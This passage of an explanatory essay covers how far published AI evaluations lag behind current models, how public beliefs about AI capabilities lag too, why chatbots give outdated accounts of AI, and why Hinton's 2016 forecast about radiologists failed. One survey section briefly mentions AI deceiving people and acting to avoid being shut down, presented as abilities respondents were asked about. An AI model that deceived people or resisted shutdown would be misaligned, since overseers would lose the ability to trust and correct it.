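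The audit found tier lag in 4,014 papers, with a median shortfall of 12.63 points. It counted a paper only if a better model from the same family existed, so the shortfall had to be above zero. The median also depends heavily on one release date. Of the comparisons, 2,588 are between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were released exactly 90 days apart according to the audit's data. That is the longest interval the audit allows. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 makes the interval 91 days, and using that date lowers the median to 8.54 points. Testing a cheaper model can also be the right choice when the question is how well AI serves people who use cheaper models, as much of the public does.

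Few papers report the settings of the models they test. Among 524 full papers about models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% made clear whether reasoning was turned on, and only 2.2% of the abstracts did. Among full papers about models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had any.

Small disadvantages can add up. If a researcher makes nine choices that each preserve 90% of what a model could achieve, and their effects are independent, the model will show only about 39% of its ability (0.9⁹). If each choice preserves 95%, it will show 63%. This is only an illustration, because real settings interact. When a paper doesn't report its settings, the researchers may still have switched on every useful feature.

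### Slow research or old models

The longest evaluation lags are in some of the most rigorous medical research. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026 from PubMed, an index of medical literature. It calculates the lag for the 5,775 records whose title or abstract named a model with a known release date. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in spring 2026.

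Some increase in the lag was inevitable. ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023, so studies of it could not yet have a long lag. Model families that get no new releases also keep aging, which raises the lag even if researchers' habits stay the same. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of model families, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters, nearly three years. Researchers' moves to newer models offset about 56% of that increase.

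The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, while the median preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) tested one that was three months old. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of model rather than to the long time it takes to plan, run and publish a trial.

They classified a model family as discontinued if its last release came before 2024, and as actively developed otherwise. Of the 58 randomised trials with a known lag, 36 (62%) had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. After adjustment for publication date, the typical lag in the other 22 trials was only 0.02 quarters, or about two days, longer than in ordinary studies of actively developed families. They reasoned that if trials tested old models because trials are slow, these 22 should have had long lags too. They concluded that researchers could largely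 close the gap by choosing newer models.

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. With only 22 trials, the true difference could be anywhere from about a month and a half shorter to slightly more than a month and a half longer. The authors acknowledge that slow research may still have some effect.

The way they sorted the trials could also hide that effect. Suppose a team started a trial with GPT-3.5 in mid-2023, when OpenAI was still updating it, and published the results in 2025. The model was current when the team chose it and outdated by publication because the trial was long, but the comparison counts this as choosing a discontinued family. Excluding all such trials removes many of the cases in which slowness would show.

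The short lags in the remaining trials are partly a result of how the study measures lag. If a paper names only GPT-4, Bin Tareaf and colleagues count from the latest version of GPT-4 available at publication, even if the researchers used the original version two years earlier. Eleven of the 22 trials named GPT-4. The study also does not show whether slow research or the choice of model contributes more to the lag.

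Submission dates give clearer evidence about peer review as a possible cause, and they show that most of the lag would have remained even if review had been instant. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 and found a median evaluation lag of 474 days. For 545 journal articles with usable dates, the newest model tested was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript. Publication took a median of 137 more days. Of the articles published after the tested model had a successor, 80.6% were submitted after the successor's release.

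The 299 days might include a late choice of model, a long experiment, months of writing or rejections from other journals. Gabashvili checked whether more demanding research used older models. At submission, models were not clearly older in complex evaluations than in simple ones, or in evaluations marked by people than in those marked by computers. This is only mild evidence against the idea that careful work explains the delay, because she could tell who had done the marking in just 40% of cases.

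### Findings that may outlast the model

How much an old model matters depends on what the researchers concluded from it. Iacono audited 40 papers and other reports published between July 2025 and July 2026 in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026). The median age of the newest model in each was 281 days. Iacono chose the 40 by hand for variety and coded them alone, so they can't represent the whole field, but the difference between journals and preprints matches the one found in larger audits.

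| Audit | Papers measured | Overall | Journal articles | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668 | 10.45 points (median gap) | 12.63 points | 2.91 points |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 | 18 months (mean lag, spring 2026) | 21 months (randomised trials only, median) | 3 months (median) |
| Gabashvili | 1,845 | 474 days (median lag) | 505 days | 218 days |
| Iacono | 40 | 281 days (median lag) | 395 days | 56 days |

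A recent preprint can still report results from old models. Three preprints in Iacono's sample went online on the same day in July 2026, and the models they tested were between 455 and 722 days old. Even when a journal published a paper three days after accepting it, the newest model tested was already about 287 days old.

Iacono argues that readers should ask whether each claim is still current, since claims in the same paper go out of date at different speeds. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" stays true, but "Large language models achieve 68%" may be false within months. Scores, rankings and statements that AI cannot do something are the most likely to become outdated when a new model comes out. Patterns of error may persist even as scores improve. Findings about people and institutions, such as how much students trust AI or how a hospital fits it into its work, often last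 longer.

The Oxford result shows why the categories aren't clear-cut. People leave important details out of their medical questions, and this finding about people may well still hold. But a newer model might ask for the missing details, which would improve the advice even if the users hadn't changed. Iacono makes the same general point and presents the categories as a proposal that nobody has yet validated.

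An outdated study is better evidence of what AI can do than of what it can't. If an old model could do a task, the best current models probably can too, unless a company has deliberately restricted them. A failure shows only that the tested model could not do the task with the settings the researchers used.

### The case for slower research

Some questions, such as how the beginners in the laboratory trial would use the models' advice, can't be answered with a quick test. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that peer-reviewed studies are necessary because without them the only checks on AI development are inside the companies. Academic researchers can provide an outside check even when their results arrive late.

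Researchers may also keep using an older model so that others can repeat their work, which is possible only while the model remains available. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,242 biomedical papers and counted each use of a model separately. In about 42% of these uses, the company had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. Of the 172 papers that had used it, 57 came out after its retirement.

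Open-weight models solve this problem because anyone can keep a copy. The best of them are only a few months behind the best closed models, so reproducibility alone can't justify a lag of 18 months. Yet open-weight models made up only 12% of the model uses that Wolfrath and colleagues counted. To reproduce a study, other researchers also need to know exactly which version it used. Of the randomised trials in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' medical dataset that named a model, only half gave enough detail in the title or abstract to identify the version.

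Cost is a stronger defence of testing older models. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat an earlier study of AI programming. Two of its research questions alone required 3,152 requests, covering 394 tasks with four kinds of feedback on two models. Anthropic also withdrew one of the models during the project, so the researchers had to finish testing it before the deadline. Groups with little money for access may have to test cheap or free models, although Gringras and Salahshoor did not measure how often this happens.

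Authors can update a study without repeating all of it. Iacono suggests choosing a few informative cases in advance, such as the hardest ones, and running them on a newer model before publication. In the programming study, running a tenth of the tasks on one new model would have taken only about 160 requests.

An old result may also still be right. None of the four audits repeated old experiments on newer models, so they show how old the evidence is but not how much of it is wrong. Two such repeats elsewhere had different outcomes, though two examples can't show which outcome is more common. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) tests whether AI invents details when it writes about a real person's life. Two models from 2026 did so for all 60 days sampled, no better than the AI text from 2025, though the procedure was not identical. In *CARE-MH* (2026), replacing older models with newer or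 substitute ones substantially changed many scores on a mental-health benchmark.

Gringras and Salahshoor looked for one indirect sign that old models were making AI seem worse than it was. They checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference across 12,660 papers. Among journal articles alone, the gap to the frontier was 0.9 points larger for papers with negative conclusions, but this was one of 14 such checks, and some differences would appear by chance. The comparison is also weak evidence about any single finding, because researchers may give newer models harder tasks.

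Running the same test on a newer model would be much more informative. In Iacono's sample, the authors had clearly done this in three of the 40 cases.

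## What the public thinks AI can do

People who judge AI by their own experience can be as out of date as an academic study, because they too may have tried an old model. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, wrote on X of "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability", as Axios' *The three realities of AI* reports. One cause he suggested was that many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT the year before and still judged AI by it. The other was that AI had improved most in technical work such as programming, mathematics and research, which most people never see it do.

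Someone who tried a free model a year ago, when it was six months behind the best one, has an impression of AI that is 18 months out of date. At METR's latest doubling time, that impression understates time horizons on software tasks by a factor of 32. The same person might try AI again and still notice little of this progress. Karpathy thought that even people who paid $200 a month would see much less improvement in search, writing and advice than in technical work. It is easier to train models automatically on technical work, and business customers pay well for it.

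ChatGPT's voice mode is an extreme example of the first cause. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that people would expect an AI they can speak with to be the smartest one, but in April 2026 the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. At the time, it gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which would make it about as old as GPT-4o. Videos of it failing simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash, had spread widely. Meanwhile, OpenAI's best paid programming tool could work for an hour and reorganise an entire code base.

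Karpathy was describing posts he had read on X, which are weak evidence about the public. But his own remarks show how quickly even an expert's view can become outdated. In October 2025, he considered AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, far from reliable, according to Fortune (2025). "They still need a lot of work," he said of the models. Six months later, he described agents that solved programming problems he would have expected to take days or weeks.

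### What free users get and how many people pay

OpenAI has since improved its free service. From 10 August 2026, free users could send unlimited text messages to GPT-5.6 Luna and press a "Think" button for longer reasoning, according to the Sina news article *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗* (2026). OpenAI may have changed this offer since. GPT-5.5 had come out only in late April, so the free model was probably no more than a few months old. A recent model can still be weaker than the company's best, and people who never press the button won't see everything the free model can do.

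Only about one in twelve ChatGPT users pays. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 100 million paying subscribers among about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026. OpenAI announced 50 million in February, but that figure left out business customers, whom DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts at a further 9 million that month. Including them, the total grew by about 70% from February to December, and the paying share rose from 6.6% to 8.3%.

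About 3% of US households were paying for AI in February 2026, according to Bank of America Institute figures reported by New England Public Media (2026). Those figures come from the bank's customers and exclude subscriptions that employers and universities pay for. Many subscribers have cheap plans. One woman in the report paid $40 a month for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini together, far less than the $200 plan Karpathy had in mind.

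Karpathy's explanation leaves out the many people who have no first-hand impression of AI to update. In February 2026, 51% of American adults did not use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). People who don't use AI depend on what others tell them, including headlines based on studies of old models. In the *Epoch AI / Ipsos National AI Usage Survey* (2026), 31% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 3% had used Claude, whose programming tool was one of the two Karpathy singled out. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind when they heard of AI, 29% of people named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. No category for programming or scientific research reached 3%.

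Ignorance may not be the main reason that people use AI so little. OpenAI describes a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this phrase was a way to avoid admitting that the product did not yet meet a clear need. If someone can't think of anything to do with a chatbot on an average day, a better model may not help. Evans did expect advertising to make it possible to offer the most powerful models for free, which would at least remove one cause of outdated impressions.

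### How fast the public's view changes

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks members of the public some of its expert panel's questions. The table shows the public's answers alongside those of the experts and superforecasters. The importance scores are average forecasts for 2040, on the ten-level scale, from people who answered in both years. The last two columns show median forecasts from spring 2026 for software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time.

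| | Importance, 2025 | Importance, 2026 | Change | Longest task at the end of 2026 | Year AI reaches eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 | 3 hours | 2037 |

The public started with the lowest estimate and changed it least, so the gap between its estimate and the experts' grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels in about nine months. The rise in the public's estimate was small and may be due to chance. Among the participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

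The forecasts for software tasks help to show whether the public was out of date about the present or expected slower growth. All three groups expected the best published figure, then 1.5 hours, to roughly double by December, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Getting from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, so the public's two medians imply one doubling in eight months and then one every seven years or more. The experts' medians imply a milder slowdown, to one doubling every two and a half to three years. The two medians may come from different people, so nobody necessarily held this exact view. But the groups' near agreement about December suggests that they mainly disagreed about the future. If the public's date turns out to be wrong, the reason will be more an error in forecasting than an outdated view of the present.

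General awareness of AI has risen more clearly. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI grew from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. It was 48% in 2026, after Pew slightly changed the question. But people can hear a lot about AI without learning what the newest models do.

### Hope and worry are not estimates of ability

The gap between experts and the public looks much larger in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. It reports that 73% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of American adults. For the economy the figures are 69% and 21%, and for medical care 84% and 44%. These figures measure whether people expect AI to have good effects, so they don't prove that the public doesn't know how capable AI is.

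The survey in Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* asked whether AI's effects over the next 20 years would be good or bad. Someone might well give a negative answer because they think AI will soon do most office work better than people. In fact, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 39% of experts. The public was also more inclined to expect AI that thinks for itself within 20 years, which 40% of adults considered likely and 48% of experts considered unlikely. Pew came closer to measuring beliefs about AI's abilities when it asked whether AI would make people more productive. Among experts, 74% thought this very or extremely likely, compared with only 17% of the public. But even that question is about AI's future effects, which someone could doubt without doubting AI's abilities.

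The answers are also a poor guide to opinion in 2026, because Pew surveyed the public in August 2024 and the experts between August and October that year, before OpenAI announced o3.

Stanford HAI compares expectations of progress more directly, using the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The public and experts agreed on only 9% of forecasts about AI's capabilities, and when they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. In one exception, the public gave AI a better chance than the experts did of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2030, and OpenAI's model solved one in September 2026. This doesn't show that the public knew more, since people unfamiliar with the problems may not have realised how hard they were supposed to be.

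An error in the report's summary also makes the gap look much wider than it is. The summary says experts expect AI to assist 80% of American work hours by 2030, compared with the public's estimate of 10%. The main text gives the experts' figure as 18%, which is less than twice the public's estimate and fits the difference of 8.2 percentage points reported elsewhere in the chapter.

Public expectations also depend heavily on how a survey asks about them. In autumn 2025, 49% of American adults thought companies would develop "expert-level" AI within two years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute described this as AI that could, among other things, conduct scientific research from start to finish without human guidance. That answer is hard to reconcile with a median date of 2037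 for eight-hour software tasks. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and it told respondents that several leading companies were already working on such systems, which may have encouraged early dates.

### Tests of what people know

The Future of Life Institute's survey also included a rare test of beliefs about what AI can do now. The polling firm asked 2,000 adults whether AI already had each of 16 abilities. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 24% answered at least 12 correctly, 61% answered between 8 and 11 correctly, and 15% answered fewer than 8 correctly. Many knew that AI could recommend films and translate text. Just under half knew that it could deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to avoid being shut down.

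Scoring in the middle group is weak evidence of knowledge. If the firm counted only whether people knew that AI could or couldn't already do something, a person guessing at random would average 8 out of 16 and land in the middle group 56% of the time. The top and bottom groups are more informative. Guessing would put about 4% of people in the top group and 40% in the bottom one, so the public clearly did better than chance.

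The test gives some evidence that worry doesn't come from ignorance. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But the test may exaggerate this link, because people who worry about AI are more likely to have heard that it can deceive people or resist shutdown, and knowing this raised their scores. Axios describes a group it calls "resisters", who understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. A survey of hopes and fears could not distinguish them from people who think AI is useless.

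Frequent use of AI was not clearly linked to knowing more about it. High scorers used AI about as much as adults in general, though 29% of low scorers had never used it. The result for vocabulary was similar in a YouGov (2026) survey, where 41% of daily AI users knew what "LLM" (large language model) stands for, compared with 34% of all adults.

Tests of this kind also go out of date. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* describes an older true-or-false quiz of 20 questions, which only 16% of American adults passed. One of the most common mistakes, made by 79%, was believing that AI could write basic software by itself. This belief was a sizable overestimate when the researchers wrote the answers, but it has since become true.

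Surveys have measured what people know about AI's mistakes in more detail. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 2,519 American adults about false statements that AI makes up. Of those surveyed, 74% knew that a confident answer might still be wrong, and 68% rejected the idea that an internet connection stops AI from making things up. Over half said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. People can easily notice such errors in everyday use, but they are unlikely to come across a new mathematical proof by AI.

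An experiment could show whether seeing a current model changes what people think AI can do. Researchers would ask participants which tasks AI can do, show a random half of them a new model at work, and ask everyone again some weeks later. Such experiments are hard to find. The closest may be *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), which tested how three common messages about these models affect people's beliefs. Messages can evidently change some beliefs about AI, but the experiment concerned mental capacities rather than practical tasks.

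Beliefs about whether AI has a mind may affect what people think it can do. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Most of the public thought that AI would need subjective experience, the capacity to feel and perceive, to work as a therapist or a judge or to write complex books. Most researchers disagreed about all three. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI already had such experience was 5%. Someone who thinks that writing complex books takes subjective experience, and that AI is very unlikely to have it, has a reason to rule out AI novelists without reading anything AI has written, and would still have that reason if the models improved.

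### People who overrate AI

Some people trust AI too much. In the Wisconsin survey, 18% of adults agreed that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written, and another 31% neither agreed nor disagreed. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that between 63% and 70% of people in Britain trusted chatbots' accuracy at least somewhat on subjects such as health, elections and the law. That trust may be reasonable when someone asks a current model a clear question, but it is riskier when people leave out important details, as participants did in the Oxford study of medical advice.

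Heavy users can make a different mistake. After watching AI finish a week's programming in an hour, they may assume it would do as well at other kinds of work. Karpathy jokingly wrote that such users suffered most from "AI Psychosis", though he thought the progress that impressed them was real. Results outside programming are more mixed. In 2026 AI still could not plan a large wedding, had difficulty choosing a laboratory's next experiment, and invented details when writing about a real person's life.

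Experienced AI users attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often than others, according to a March 2026 Anthropic report cited by Axios. Practice may explain this, but people whose work suits AI are also more likely to keep using it, so their success is a poor guide to what a beginner in another job would achieve. People who follow AI closely can also misread the public, as AI Digest's participants did when they greatly overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's top problem.

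### Why chatbots give outdated accounts of AI

People who ask a chatbot what AI can do may get an answer that is a year or more out of date. A model learns most of its facts from text written before a date called its *training cutoff*. Its developer then spends months preparing it for release, and people keep using it for months afterwards.

Companies publish cutoff dates for many models, but these can be misleading. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, in *LLMLagBench*, estimated the dates independently with more than 1,700 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and looked for the month in which a model's scores dropped sharply. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, averaged 1.57 on events from November 2024, 0.63 on those from December and 0.14 on those from January 2025. Some models had more than one drop, and the table gives the latest.

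| Model | Company's stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Release | Months from measured cutoff to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | December 2024 | May 2025 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | None given | July 2024 | August 2025 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | December 2024 | November 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | January 2025 | November 2025 | 10 |

If someone had asked Gemini 3 Pro about AI in June 2026, with web search off, the answer would have been based on text written up to about 18 months earlier. The answer would have included almost nothing about AI's gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, let alone the unit distance result. Even without this delay, a model's training text would mostly describe earlier models, because nobody outside the company could have written about the new model's abilities before it existed. A developer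 can add facts about a new model late in training, but this won't necessarily change everything else the model has learned about what AI can't do.

Asking a chatbot for its cutoff is not a reliable way to check it. Pęzik and colleagues found that models' answers often differed from the measured dates by months or years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave September 2022, 18 months before its measured cutoff. The date ChatGPT's voice mode gave Willison is therefore only a rough clue to the age of the model behind it.

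Web search can correct a chatbot's outdated account of AI, but the chatbot may answer from its training data instead when a question doesn't mention a date, such as "Can AI prove important theorems?" When it does search, it may find recent articles about old models. Users can reduce both problems by asking for results from the past month and for the name and release date of the model behind each result.

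## Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists: when experts at the frontier are wrong

Someone who knows exactly what AI can do today can still be wrong about its effects. In 2016 few people knew more about neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, than Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. He said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, because AI would soon do better. Ten years later, the United States and Britain both have more radiologists and are short of them.

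### What Hinton said and what he has conceded

The economist Joshua Gans heard the forecast at a conference in Toronto. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, he gives the main sentence as "People should stop training radiologists now." According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton's reason was that AI would have broader experience than any human radiologist. In an interview quoted in a forum thread on the radiology website AuntMinnie (2017), Hinton said that "in five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He called this "completely obvious", though he allowed that it might take ten years. He also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet noticed.

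The longer deadline runs out at the end of 2026. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists* reports that in May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His defence that he meant only image analysis fits his sentence about deep learning better than his advice to stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if they do little besides analyse images.

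He went further in June 2026, calling the forecast "a bad prediction" in an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He had not expected cheaper reading to lead hospitals to do more scans. He had also known too little about the job, having based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did not particularly like people and had found a job that involved only interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he now thinks he underestimated the time needed by a factor of about three, which would move his five-year date from 2021 to 2031.

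Hinton's forecast combined a claim about what AI could do with assumptions about how hospitals would use it and how many radiologists they would then need, and some of these parts have proved more accurate than others.

### How well AI reads scans

On narrow tests, AI caught up sooner than Hinton had predicted. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since sold models that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases.

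Most of these models look for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60% concern stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American scans. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a hospital the model was not trained on. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding. Developers tend to leave blurred and ambiguous images out of the training data, so models learn mainly from cases that doctors find easy.

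Good test results may not carry over when doctors and software work together, either. American regulators approved software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, after trials in which it had helped radiologists. A later study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using such software did 20% more biopsies but didn't find more cancers. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's marks found about half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without it found 68%. Many of those using the software had apparently assumed that a film without marks showed no cancer. Those programs were primitive, so they are weak evidence about how well today's AI reads a scan. But the results were similar to those of the laboratory trial in which AI with excellent virology scores barely helped beginners.

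The products have improved since Mousa wrote in September 2025. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, notes that some systems can now produce a preliminary interpretation of a scan. On this part of the forecast, Hinton was right about many single findings but too early about the full range of images radiologists read.

### What hospitals do with AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,451 AI medical devices by the end of 2025, including 1,104 for radiology, according to a summary by the company IntuitionLabs. By September 2026 the FDA's list had 1,614 entries. If radiology's share has stayed at 76%, about 1,230 of those are for radiology. In his June interview, Hinton said around a hundred systems for interpreting scans had been approved. Some of the devices on the list do things other than interpret scans, but his figure still looks out of date, and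 it understates how far AI has spread in radiology.

The best data on use come from Britain, because every radiology department in the National Health Service answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026. The census found that 75% of departments used AI and 58% used it to help interpret images. Of those using it for interpretation, 13% said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and the rest had noticed no change. So only about 7.5% of all departments (58% × 13%) said AI interpretation had reduced their workload. The answers are department heads' impressions over a single year, and some of the tools were new.

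One British radiologist said AI slowed down stroke reports because its results were often wrong and had to be checked. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, similarly said that when tools flag possible problems, somebody has to work out which flags are false.

A hospital that fully trusted AI might still be unable to use it without a radiologist, just as cardiologists convinced by the streptokinase trials could not always give the drug. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA also sets a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor. The software's makers have to show that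 it will reject any scan it isn't competent to read, and they need new approval whenever they retrain it. Many malpractice insurers don't cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks such rules are the main obstacle. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that, if regulation allowed it, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI." Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Nobody can settle this disagreement while the rules stand, but hospitals have adopted AI much more readily as an assistant than as a replacement.

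### Jobs, pay and training posts

The prediction that radiologists would become unnecessary has failed so far. The table combines the British census, a Yale study reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, the 2026 results of the US training match from AuntMinnie (2026), and a pay survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
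| US radiologists in practice | 2010 to 2022 | Up 12% |
| US training posts in diagnostic radiology | 2022 to 2026 | Up 10%, from 1,129 to 1,239 |
| US training posts in interventional radiology | 2022 to 2026 | Up 42%, from 168 to 238 |
| Average pay of US radiologists | 2024 to 2025 | Up 9%, to $571,000 |
| UK radiologists, excluding trainees and temporary staff (full-time equivalent) | 2020 to 2025 | Up 22%, from 3,705 to 4,513 |
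| Applicants per UK training post | 2013 to 2025 | Up from about 4 to 11 |

American medical students may be losing interest in radiology. APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, counted 15.5% fewer applicants for diagnostic posts than in 2023, and unfilled posts rose from one in 2022 to 25 in 2026. Fear of AI could be a reason, but it has not kept British doctors away.

Commentators often say that radiologists kept their jobs because reading scans is only part of their work. This can't be the whole explanation. If reading takes up a share *s* of radiologists' time and AI saves a share *f* of that, the number of radiologists needed for the same volume of work falls to

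1 − *s* × *f*

of what it was. British consultants spend 48% of their time reporting on scans. If AI did all of that (*f* = 1) and needed no supervision, hospitals would need only 52% as many consultants. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that Britain now has 68% of the consultants it needs, so the shortage would become a surplus of nearly a third. With demand growing by 5.9% a year, the recent rate for complex scans, it would take about 11 years for the number needed to return to its old level. Radiologists are still in demand mainly because AI has not taken over the reading.

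Demand for scans could grow faster if reading them became cheaper, as Hinton now argues. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 98% more productive on CT scans within a year, yet none lost their jobs. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Following Hinton's advice would have worsened Britain's shortage of radiologists. Training takes nearly six years there, so if every country had stopped training radiologists in 2017, the supply of new consultants would have ended around 2022. At the 2025 departure rate of 3.1% a year, the workforce would have shrunk by about 9% over the next three years. It actually grew by about 12%. Britain would therefore have had roughly a fifth fewer consultants in 2025 than it did.

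### Who knew what in 2016

Hinton had peak knowledge of neural networks. Two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with him, and Gans recalls that neither objected. Their silence was weak evidence for the forecast because they were experts in the same subject and had no special knowledge of hospitals.

Gans thinks Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over diagnosis, but not to give advice about training radiologists. Gans found the whole argument compelling when he heard it, but changed his mind about the advice after he and his co-authors studied radiologists' work for their book *Prediction Machines*. They found five roles that people would keep for some time, including choosing which image to take, guiding procedures with live images and overruling the machine. Other specialists might take over these roles, so they did not conclude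 that radiologists were safe.

Radiologists knew what their working day involved, who paid for it and who would be sued after a mistake, but they knew much less about how fast neural networks would improve. They also disagreed about the future. A trainee who wrote about the subject in The New Republic found that some colleagues shared Hinton's view. Hinton's picture of the job also fits some radiologists quite well, such as the roughly 10% of British consultant radiologists who work mainly for companies that read scans remotely.

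Hinton's forecast limits Yudkowsky's argument about peak knowledge but doesn't refute it. The argument concerns when the best-informed people can build something, not when hospitals will buy it or whom they will then employ. However, Hinton was also too early in his forecast of how well neural networks would read scans, which was within his own field. He knew what neural networks could do in 2016, so he misjudged their future progress rather than relying on outdated knowledge.

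### Reasons not to defer to people at the frontier

Many people at the frontier of AI make money from high expectations. Hinton worked part-time for Google in 2016. But commercial interest doesn't always favour bold forecasts. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, has said that people who predict the end of radiology confuse reading scans with the whole job. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, co-founded a company that sells AI to radiologists. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that replacing them never made much sense, a view his customers presumably welcome.

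The people on the other side have interests too. The Royal College of Radiologists campaigns for more training posts, and Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* shows that Katz wants to spend less on radiologists. Ignoring everyone with a stake would leave almost nobody who knows the subject, so it is more useful to look for figures that outsiders can check or admissions against the speaker's interest.

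Enthusiasm can bias a whole field even when money doesn't. People who expect a technology to fail rarely spend their careers on it, so agreement among its researchers partly reflects who chose to enter the field. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades while most of his colleagues doubted them, and when the networks succeeded, he had good reason to trust his own judgment over the sceptics'. The same selection affects radiology, because students who think the job is doomed can choose another specialty. But enthusiasm doesn't make a forecast false. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists were too optimistic about hydrogen but not optimistic enough about AI.

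Hinton was wrong mainly because he was too far from the people who would use the software. He based his picture of the profession on one former student, and a few days in a hospital would probably have corrected it. Users have the opposite weakness, since a radiologist annoyed by a stroke tool in 2025 has learned a lot about that tool but very little about what an AI company is testing now. A sensible outsider would ask Hinton how soon software could read a chest scan, and ask the radiologist what else would have to change before a hospital could rely on it.

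### AI as a normal technology

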